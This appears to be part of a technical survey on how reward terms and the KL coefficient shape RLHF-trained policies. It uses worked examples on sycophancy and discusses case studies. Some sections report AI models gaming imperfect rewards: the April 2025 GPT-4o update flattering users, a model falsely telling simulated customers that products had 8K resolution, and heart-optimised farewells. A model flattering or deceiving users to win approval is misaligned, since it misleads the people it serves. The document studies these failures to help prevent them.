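A developer may find it easier to set a minimum level of average approval than to choose a weight for it. Suppose the developer wants to maximise quality minus the KL penalty while keeping average approval at or above c. As with the safety constraint of Wachi and colleagues, the solution is the policy that is optimal when λa is added to the reward, where λ ≥ 0 is the smallest approval weight that meets the requirement.

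The table of averages above therefore also gives the weight needed to meet a required average approval. A requirement of 0.46 corresponds to a weight of 1, and one of 0.83 to a weight of 4. A requirement of 0.20 or less needs no weight, because the policy trained on quality alone already meets it. The weight is the rate at which the best attainable value of quality minus penalty falls as the requirement rises. Raising the requirement by 0.01 lowers that value by about 0.01 at 0.46 and by about 0.04 at 0.83.

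Dymetman's duality result expresses the same trade-off in units of divergence. The smallest KL divergence at which a policy can reach a given set of average scores changes with the average of term i at a rate equal to the effective weight, w_i/β. At an effective weight of 2, raising that average by 0.01 requires about 0.02 more divergence if the other averages stay the same.

Shapira and colleagues use a constraint to design a correction for sycophancy. Among the policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference does, they look for the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The solution subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response, where

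λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

and m₁ and m₀ are the reference policy's averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses. The same formula can cap flattery at its reference probability of 10%. At an approval weight of 1 the flattering response has a probability of only 8%, so the penalty is zero. At a weight of 2 it has 18%, and a penalty of 0.33 brings it down to exactly 10%. Applying this to real models requires a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect one may exploit its errors. They did not test the correction in training.

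Other methods set the weight during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier λ on a cost for harmful content. In an experiment in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the policy's cost was above the limit and fell once the cost was below it. Looser limits produced more helpful but less harmless models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) covers rewards that combine terms weighted by the developer with terms weighted by multipliers. Both kinds of term enter the sum in the same way, and for fixed multipliers the optimal policy has the usual closed form.

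Implementation details can change these trade-offs. *Safe RLHF* subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, so the objective has a KL coefficient of (β/2)(1 + λ). Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore halves the effective weight of helpfulness as well as adding weight on harmlessness. However high λ goes, the effective weight of harmlessness stays below 2/β. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a constrained version of PPO that is designed to keep each reward model's score at a target, because pushing the score higher would reduce true quality. Its multipliers range from −1 to 1, so a term above its target can receive a negative weight. The 2025 version clips the multipliers to this range, whereas an earlier implementation limited them with a smooth function, which kept them high for too long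 after the policy had met the constraints.

### Tracing the whole trade-off surface

If a policy follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70%, its average scores mix theirs in the same proportions. If all distributions are available, the attainable combinations of average scores therefore form a convex set. Every point on the edge of a convex set has a flat surface through it with the whole set on one side. The tilt of this surface gives a set of weights, and the point maximises the corresponding weighted sum. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this argument for a system that trades errors against cost when deciding whether to pass a question on to a further model. KL divergence is itself convex, so the argument still works when low divergence is one of the aims. Varying the effective weights then traces every efficient combination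 of average scores and divergence, except for extremes such as a policy that always flatters, which would need an infinite weight.

The argument holds only if policies can be randomised. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) credit Lu and colleagues (2022) with the proof for reinforcement learning and show that the result fails when every policy must be deterministic. Suppose the mixed response scored only 0.3 on approval, with quality still at 0.6, and there were no KL penalty. Neither of the other responses beats it on both terms, but no pair of weights makes it the best choice. A policy that is candid 65% of the time and flattering 35% of the time beats it on both, averaging 0.65 on quality and 0.35 on approval.

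Qiu and colleagues add that weights can give poor control even over randomised policies. Without a KL penalty, the attainable averages form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows this for a general class of decision problems. With the original scores, any approval weight between 0.57 and 2 would produce the mixed response every time, and at exactly 2 any blend of the mixed and flattering responses would be equally good. The KL penalty rounds off the corners, so each set of weights has one optimal policy, which changes smoothly with the weights.

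Equal steps in weight still don't give equal steps along the front. In the example, going from a weight of 0 to 1 adds 0.26 to average approval, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.16. *SURF* (2026) gives a rule for choosing weights so that the resulting policies are evenly spaced along the front.

A real network may also miss part of the front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that weighted sums are guaranteed to reach the whole front only if the class of policies is closed under mixing, and it calls this condition an idealisation for any single parameterised model. A network might be able to represent two policies well but have no parameter setting that reproduces a mixture of them.

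### Writing arbitrary habits into a model

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tests how a small reward for an arbitrary habit changes a model. The practical aim is to mark models trained on another company's scores. The model in training (the student) writes all the responses, and a second language model (the evaluator) returns only a number for each. Ordinary text watermarks don't help because the student never sees text from the evaluator.

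Under its instructions, the evaluator grades each response from 0 to 100 and then checks which of two styles it uses. For code, the styles are double or single quotation marks. For mathematics, they are starting the conclusion with "Therefore" or "So". If the response scores at least 60 and clearly shows one style, the evaluator adds 5 points for the preferred style or subtracts 5 for the other. It keeps the result between 0 and 100 and returns only the final score.

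For the single-habit tests, Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the evaluator and trained two smaller students with GRPO. Training made one pass over the prompts, with 16 responses to each and a KL coefficient of 0.04. They mainly compared a marked model with a clean one that had the same random seed but ordinary scores, and repeated this comparison with four seeds. They also evaluated the student before reinforcement learning. Sham models trained on scores that favoured unrelated habits served as references for a detection test.

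The outcome is alignment. Of the correct responses that clearly showed one of the two alternatives, it is the share that showed the preferred one. Claude Opus 5 identified the habits, human annotators checked 10% of its labels, and programs checked whether the answers were correct. All the test sets were separate from the training data. The table gives the average difference between marked and clean models in percentage points.

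| Student | Test set | Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HumanEval+ (code) | +17.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | MBPP+ (code) | +33.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (mathematics) | +43.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SVAMP (mathematics) | +64.9 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval+ (code) | +9.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | MBPP+ (code) | +10.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | GSM8K (mathematics) | +6.0 | +0.7 |
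| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | SVAMP (mathematics) | +11.8 | −0.3 |

The small effect on accuracy fits the response formula, because quotation marks and closing words should have almost no covariance with correctness. Li and colleagues also prove that the adjustment can't reverse the order of two responses whose original scores differ by more than 10 points.

Based on the formula, one possible reason the same adjustment moved Llama much further than Qwen is that Llama varied more between the two alternatives before training. The students also differ in size and in how quickly they learn, which could explain the gap too.

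Other runs rewarded four habits together, assigning one to each prompt. Alignment rose by 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine combinations of student and evaluator. In the strongest case, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the habits were problem-solving strategies, such as using or avoiding coordinates in geometry. On six test sets not used in training, alignment rose by 14.8 to 19.1 points for code and 8.9 to 11.6 for mathematics.

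An appendix varies the size of the adjustment for this pair of models:

| Adjustment (share of the reward range) | Rise in alignment (points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 4.2 |
| 2.5% | 11.5 |
| 5% | 15.4 |
| 10% | 17.2 |

Accuracy was 0.5 points above the clean model's at 5% and 0.35 points below it at 10%. The flattening could mean that the policy was running out of variation in the habits. It could also come from GRPO, which divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation and so cancels part of any increase in the adjustment.

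Li and colleagues derive the size of the effect for the ideal optimum. If δ(y) is the change that the habit makes to a response's score, the marked and clean policies differ in their log-odds between two responses by

[δ(x,y₁) − δ(x,y₂)] / β

This is the log-odds formula for an added reward term. If δ is +5 for one response and −5 for the other, and β is 0.04, the log-odds would shift by 250, so the student would practically always choose the preferred response. The measured shifts are far smaller. The largest rise, 64.9 points, is a shift of only about 3 in the log-odds of the overall rates if it runs from about 18% to 82%.

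Li and colleagues warn that the closed form is only a qualitative guide, because GRPO standardises the rewards and the coefficient of 0.04 doesn't apply to the raw 100-point scale. The single training pass may also have ended well before the optimum, and the evaluator may not have followed its instructions exactly. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect and the weak side effect on accuracy, but it can't confirm the factor 1/β.

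Li and colleagues tried to detect the mark by comparing eight marked models with 100 clean and sham models for each of the two settings they audited. All eight scored higher than every clean or sham model, and none of 40 controls from other model families crossed the detection threshold.

The mark also survived further GRPO training with ordinary scores. Llama's alignment gain on GSM8K went from 43.6 to 43.4 points after 1,024 steps. We would expect this from the product form, because the second run penalised divergence from the marked model rather than the original one, and its reward neither favoured nor penalised the habit. Rewarding the opposite habits removed much more of the mark, cutting the Qwen3 student's gain from 15.4 to 1.8 points after 2,048 steps.

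## What happens when a reward term is added or replaced

Besides changing a term's weight, a developer can change what it measures, for example by replacing expert judgements with user ratings or an old reward model with a new one. The effect on the optimal policy depends only on the difference between the old and new scores.

### The substitution formula

Suppose the developer replaces r_i with another score, s_i, and keeps the weights, β and the reference policy as they were. The new reward is the old one plus w_i(s_i − r_i), so the new optimum is a tilt of the old one:

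π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp((w_i/β) [s_i(x,y) − r_i(x,y)])

In the feedback example, replacing quality q with approval a at the same weight of 1 has this effect:

| Response | Trained on quality | a − q | Factor | Trained on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.72 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Mixed | 0.26 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.57 |
| Flattering | 0.02 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.26 |

The flattering response becomes 13 times as likely. The mixed response gains the most probability, although its score rises by only 0.1, because the candid response loses so much.

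Adding a term is equivalent to replacing a score that is zero for every response, and removing a term is equivalent to replacing its score with zero. If the new and old scores differ by the same amount for every response to a prompt, the replacement has no effect on the policy for that prompt. A trait keeps its old frequency if it is statistically independent of the difference between the new and old scores, over the old policy's responses to each prompt.

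Two scores can rank all responses identically and still give different policies. If the new score is the old one divided by ten, the policy moves back towards the reference. The average of the new score then falls, even though training now rewards it directly. Replacing r_i with s_i is equivalent to adding s_i − r_i as a new term with weight w_i, so only the average of that difference is guaranteed not to fall.

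### Disagreement on rare responses

A developer might test a new score by comparing it with the old one on responses sampled from the old policy. Suppose a new quality score matches the old one on the candid and mixed responses but mistakenly gives the flattering response 2 instead of 0. The two scores then agree on about 98 of every 100 sampled responses. But replacing the old score with the new one multiplies the flattering response's unnormalised probability by e⁴, about 55. This raises its probability from 2% to 52% and lowers the candid response's to 35%.

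More generally, suppose the scores agree except on a group of responses with total probability p under the old policy, where the new score is higher by d. Under the new policy, the odds of a response from this group are

[p/(1 − p)] · exp(w_i d/β)

As in the earlier example of rare agreement, a group of responses with a probability of 0.1% under the old policy has a probability of about one half under the new policy when w_i d/β is 7. A random sample of 300 responses from the old policy would include none from this group about three times in four.

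### Outweighing and dilution

Adding a reward term can lower the average score on an existing term without reducing the existing term's effective weight. In the feedback example with an approval weight of 2, quality still adds 2 to the log-odds of candour over flattery, but approval subtracts 4, so average quality falls.

Dilution means the effective weight of the old term itself falls. This happens if the developer rescales the weights so that they still sum to one, or if the new term increases the spread of the combined reward, which the training code then normalises. It also happens if β rises, for instance when an automatic controller raises it in response to a larger divergence.

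Adding a reward term and diluting an existing one to make room for it can have different effects on responses that tie on the new term. Suppose two answers please the user equally, but one contains an error that the user won't notice, so the correct answer scores 1 on quality and the other scores 0. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, the optimal policy favours the correct one by 7.4 to 1, and adding approval at any weight leaves these odds unchanged. If the developer instead halves the quality weight to make room for approval, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1, so the error becomes more likely even though the answers tie on approval.

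### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, made its primary reward less influential, and that this reward had previously kept sycophancy down. It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

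This description fits either outweighing or dilution. If the primary weight and β were fixed, the thumbs signal could have outweighed the primary reward but not diluted it. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, the normalisation or the KL coefficient, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The company could investigate by comparing the old and new models on pairs of answers that the thumbs signal scores equally, although the other changes in the update would complicate the comparison.

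Other accounts go further than the published evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) states that OpenAI applied heavier weights to user satisfaction, but OpenAI reported only that it had added a signal. Lambert says in his course that the user signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move. The response formula partly supports this, because a term's average rises faster when its score varies more among the policy's current responses. But a term that varies a lot can still have little effect on the optimum if its effective weight is small.

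The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also lists fresher data and changes to memory, which carries information about the user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed when combined. In the formula, memory changes the prompt, and fresher data may change the reference policy.

Several changes that look harmless alone can have a large joint effect, because their contributions to the log-odds add up. In the feedback example, when the policy is trained on quality, the flattering response has 3% of the combined probability of the candid and flattering responses. One change that adds 1.5 to its log-odds raises this share to 11%, and three such changes raise it to 71%. The size of the real contributions is unknown.

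OpenAI's tests before release were poorly suited to finding the problem. OpenAI compared models on small groups of users, partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model did well. Training had just rewarded answers predicted to score well on similar ratings, so the new model was likely to do well whether or not its answers had improved. No release test specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

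### A user signal with published weights

An experiment at Meta is similar to the GPT-4o case, and its reward weights are public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

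Compared with the version without the new term, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell, more so at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. Han and colleagues also found that too much weight on hearts led the model to end its answers with repetitive lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts when closing a conversation warmly, so farewells and hearts were probably correlated in the data.

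The heart predictor had looked reliable before training. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Han and colleagues hadn't optimised any of those models directly for hearts, so the correlation was weak evidence of how the predictor would score the responses such training would favour. Hearts rose in the live test, which suggests that the predictor still tracked what users would click. The problem was that clicks are an imperfect measure of a good answer.

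The fall in helpfulness is harder to explain with the closed form. Han and colleagues found that helpfulness and predicted hearts were positively correlated, so if the correlation holds among answers to the same prompt, the response formula predicts that more weight on hearts would raise helpfulness. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so no response received the weighted sum. If the policy could fit each prompt independently, more weight on hearts wouldn't change its answers to the helpfulness prompts. Han and colleagues suggest that optimising for hearts leaves less of the optimisation budget for the other aims. Such competition for training or network capacity would be a form of dilution that the formula leaves out.

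### Feedback before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed only the kind of feedback used in training. A chatbot advised simulated customers who couldn't see all the products' features. In one condition, the evaluator compared conversations right after the advice. In the other, the evaluator also saw what happened next, such as whether the customer's purchase had the feature they wanted.

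Liang and colleagues measured the customers' true utility as well as their satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so on average the customers would have been better off buying nothing. With feedback after the outcome, both rose and utility became positive. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three options had that resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the other model told the customer that none did. The substitution formula predicts a difference in this direction, since the two kinds of feedback differ most on answers that make false promises.

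A language model played both the customer and the evaluator in the main experiments, but feedback given after the outcome also did better in a study with human participants. The swap also changed behaviour outside shopping advice. Training on immediate feedback lowered the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while training on delayed feedback raised it. The closed form can't predict this spillover because it treats each prompt separately.

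### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the entire learned reward with a measure of length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

where L is a target length of 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Language models then compared the answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they preferred the new answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets. The starting models averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens.

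| Method | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned rewards, partly because the learned rewards themselves largely tracked length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after ordinary training, only 2% of the gain in learned reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

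Policies with similar win rates can still behave differently. On WebGPT, the model trained on the learned reward wrote answers almost twice as long as those of the model trained on length. The judges may also have favoured longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

The closed form predicts that, at the optimum, a length reward can change how long the answers are but not which ones the model prefers among those of a given length, because answers of equal length have equal reward. Yet on WebGPT, the trained model beat the longest-of-8 method with shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that training improved more than length, and suspect that the KL penalty led the model to write more descriptive text.

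At the exact optimum, the penalty couldn't have had that effect. The judges may have preferred medium-length answers, or training may have moved the policy in a direction the optimum doesn't explain. At the stated coefficient, lengthening an answer that is below the WebGPT target by ten tokens multiplies its odds by about five. The average of 118 tokens, well short of 156, therefore suggests that training was still far from the optimum. The results without a penalty are easier to explain, because every answer of exactly the target length is equally good, including one that repeats itself.

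Singhal and colleagues also added a length penalty to the learned reward. On RLCD, the average answer shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, and the judges preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary RLHF answers 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training did not increase the reward.

### Rewarding at random

If the reward is a coin toss that doesn't depend on the response, every response has the same expected reward and the optimal policy is the reference policy. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse.

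*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how much each update can change the policy, may reinforce habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The second is that the model may have memorised the test. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The third is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and the result depends on how strong the model is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards made reasoning worse.

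*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two starting models trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. It proposes that random updates can make useful behaviour more accessible if the model can already produce it. A change in behaviour after a reward swap may therefore not be caused by the new reward. Training another copy of the starting model on random rewards would show how much of the change occurs without an informative reward.

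### A reward for staying in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that was trained mainly to get correct answers and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To correct this in the next model, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the new term. Language consistency stayed stable with the term, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with the term performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek kept the term despite the lower coding score because it makes the reasoning easier for people to read.

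Under the formula, a side effect of this kind comes from a negative covariance between the added reward and accuracy. If correct solutions to coding problems mix languages slightly more often than incorrect ones, rewarding language consistency lowers accuracy. DeepSeek published the results only as curves for one model, so the drop could also be chance variation between runs.

The sizes are even harder to compare with the closed form. In the main training run, the KL coefficient was 0.001 and the language term had no separate weight, so its nominal effective weight was 1,000. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer tied the policy to the original model. Because successive tilts multiply, each replacement let the same reward tilt the policy further. GRPO's group normalisation also changes the weight.

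In a later stage, DeepSeek added reward models trained on preferences, but used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer training with the helpfulness reward model could raise the reward while performance on programming contests fell. Limiting the number of steps can reduce the effect of a flawed term in practice, although the formula for the optimal policy doesn't include training time.

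### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues accidentally replaced a reward with its negative while training a model to continue stories in a positive tone. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, and they report that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

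The objective was probably −E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), since the text was fluent and Ziegler and colleagues say that training still kept the model close to natural language. Literally flipping both signs would instead give −E[r] + β KL(π‖π_ref), which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference, most easily by writing gibberish. The bug could have produced the first objective by flipping the sign of the whole training reward, including the penalty, and also flipping the penalty separately, which would restore its sign. This also fits their remark that flipping the reward alone usually produces incoherent text.

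If the sign of the reward r is flipped, the optimal policy is the reference policy tilted by −r/β, which equals the intended optimum tilted by −2r/β. In the feedback example, flipping the sign of the quality term changes the probability of the candid response from 0.72 to 0.23, the mixed response from 0.26 to 0.42, and the flattering response from 0.02 to 0.35.

The KL penalty kept the text readable but couldn't keep it harmless, because the reference policy could already write fluent explicit text. If the reference produces a kind of text with probability p, a policy that always produces it must have a divergence of at least log(1/p). In their normal sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10. If the faulty run had the same target, the model could have always written a kind of text that the reference produced only once in 22,000 samples.

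## How the KL coefficient limits the pull of a new criterion

Lowering β raises every effective weight by the same factor, whereas raising one nominal weight changes the balance between the terms.

In the feedback example with quality and approval both at weight 1 and β = 0.5, the candid, mixed and flattering responses have probabilities of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.08. Doubling the approval weight changes them to 0.12, 0.70 and 0.18. Halving β instead gives 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05. Both changes double the effective weight of approval from 2 to 4, but halving β also doubles the effective weight of quality, so the flattering response becomes less likely instead of more likely.

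Lowering β never reduces the average total reward, but it can reduce the average of a single term. In this example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the effective weight of quality from 2 to 10, yet average quality falls from 0.71 to 0.62. It falls because the policy concentrates on the mixed response, which has the highest total reward (1.3, against 1.0 for the other two).

### Divergence grows as β falls

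Let t = 1/β. Substituting the optimal policy into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) = t E[R] − log Z(x)

where R is the total reward. When t increases, log Z(x) changes at the rate E[R], and E[R] changes at the rate Var(R). The derivative of the divergence is therefore E[R] + t Var(R) − E[R] = t Var(R), or in terms of β:

dKL/dβ = −Var(R)/β³

A variance is never negative, so lowering β never reduces the divergence. The divergence stays constant only if all the responses the policy can produce have the same reward. A developer can therefore set a limit on the divergence instead of choosing β. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the solution in that case, which is the same tilted policy with β chosen to meet the limit.

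Raising a single weight has no such guarantee, because the divergence changes at the rate Cov(r_i, R)/β², which can be negative. When the developer in the feedback example adds approval at a weight of 1 to the quality reward, the divergence falls from 0.12 to 0.04. The two rewards push the policy in opposite directions, so adding approval brings it back towards the reference. The candid response still loses almost half of its probability, which a developer who watched only the divergence would miss.

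The next table shows the effect of β when approval is the only reward, at a weight of 1.

| β | Candid | Mixed | Flattering | Average approval | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
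| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.62 |

As β approaches zero, the probability of the flattering response approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 10, about 2.30, because the reference gives that response 10% of the time. Phan and colleagues also show that the divergence stays below the reward's range divided by β. This bound is loose here, since at β = 0.1 it is 10 and the actual divergence is 1.62.

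### The reward advantage a rare response needs

Suppose a response has probability p under the reference, and its reward is higher by d than that of every other response, all of which score the same. Under the optimal policy, it reaches a probability of one half when

d = β log((1 − p)/p)

For small p, this is close to β log(1/p). If the other responses have different rewards, the comparison is with β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over those responses under the reference policy. This value lies between their average reward and their highest reward.

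| Probability under the reference | d at β = 0.5 | d at β = 0.05 | d at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| One in a million | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| One in a trillion | 13.8 | 1.4 | 0.028 |

The reward advantage a response needs to become likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. A one-in-a-trillion response needs only twice the advantage of a one-in-a-million response, whereas dividing β by ten divides the required advantage by ten. At β = 0.001, the coefficient in DeepSeek-R1's main training run, an advantage of 0.014 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 would make a one-in-a-million response as likely as all the others together.

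A response with probability zero under the reference stays at zero, because the formula multiplies that probability by a finite factor. Exact zeros are rare, since language models give every token a small positive probability unless the sampling code cuts off the unlikely ones. In practice the limit is sampling, because training uses responses drawn from the policy, and a run that draws a million responses will almost certainly never draw a particular one-in-a-trillion response. The policy can still reach that response in stages if similar but more common responses also score well, because each stage makes the next one less rare.

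### How much reward a given divergence can buy

A second limit holds for every policy, optimal or not. It needs an assumption about the tails of the reward under the reference policy. A reward is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if, for every number t,

log E_ref[exp(t(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ t²σ²/2

This means roughly that very high and very low rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mroueh shows that under this assumption

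E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π_ref))

The proof that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give for a closely related bound takes a few lines. With β = 1, no policy can raise E[f] − KL above log E_ref[exp(f)], for any function f. Taking f = t(r − E_ref[r]) and applying the assumption gives

t · gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 KL)/σ, which makes the bound tightest, gives the result. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policy attains the bound at every β, with the average reward rising by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²).

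The proof doesn't assume that the policy was trained on r, so the bound limits how far any sub-Gaussian score can rise or fall, including an auxiliary term or a trait that nobody rewarded. Doubling the possible change requires four times the divergence.

A score with range Δ always satisfies the assumption with σ = Δ/2, so its average can change by at most Δ√(KL/2). In the table above, the divergence at β = 0.5 allows a gain of 0.36 in approval, and the actual gain is 0.28. Once the divergence reaches 2, this limit equals the whole range and no longer constrains the average. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 in their sentiment runs, well above this threshold.

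Most learned reward models have no fixed range, as Mroueh points out, so the bound depends on the assumption about the tails of the reward distribution. If the tails are sub-Gaussian, no training algorithm can beat the bound, but with heavier tails a policy can gain reward faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

### When several kinds of answer survive

Many questions have several good answers, but training often makes a model settle on one of them, a problem known as mode collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) traces much of this problem to the objective. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher reward by odds of exp(gap/β) to 1, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 2.7 × 10⁴³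 to 1.

At β = 0.001, the odds between two answers stay within 10 to 1 only if their rewards differ by less than 2.3β, or 0.0023. A learned reward model will usually score two equally good answers further apart than that. Small auxiliary terms can also have a large effect. A style term with a range of 1 and a nominal weight of 0.01 has an effective weight of 0.01/β = 10, so it can multiply the odds between two correct answers by 22,000.

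When the reference favours one answer and the reward favours another, both are equally likely at

β = [R(y₂) − R(y₁)] / log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two good regions, where the rarer one had a reward of 1 and the more common one 0.75. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched from favouring the common region to favouring the rarer one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. In the feedback example, with approval as the only reward, flattery becomes more likely than the mixed response at β = 0.22.

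*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same closed form. It includes a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimal policy gives a positive probability to every response that the reference can produce. This rules out probabilities of exactly zero, but a response could still have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, and nobody would ever see it.

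GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equally rewarded answers, whose odds relative to each other should stay the same as in the reference model at any β. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

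The closed form explains only part of this result. At the optimum, the policy should have kept the same ratio of 2s to 1s, however small. The training process must have made it lose the 2s or settle on them. One likely cause is that a policy that happens to write more 1s in a batch gets more reward for writing them, and so drifts towards them. In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' toy problem, GRPO kept both rewarded regions at every positive β, which suggests that this drift isn't inevitable.

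*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes policies' concentration on one cluster of good responses to the direction of the KL penalty, which has a reputation for causing it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this reputation comes from policies too simple to represent the whole target, and that a flexible enough policy would match every cluster in it. When they penalised KL(π_ref‖π) instead, the optimal policy had the form β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, and it could also concentrate on one cluster.

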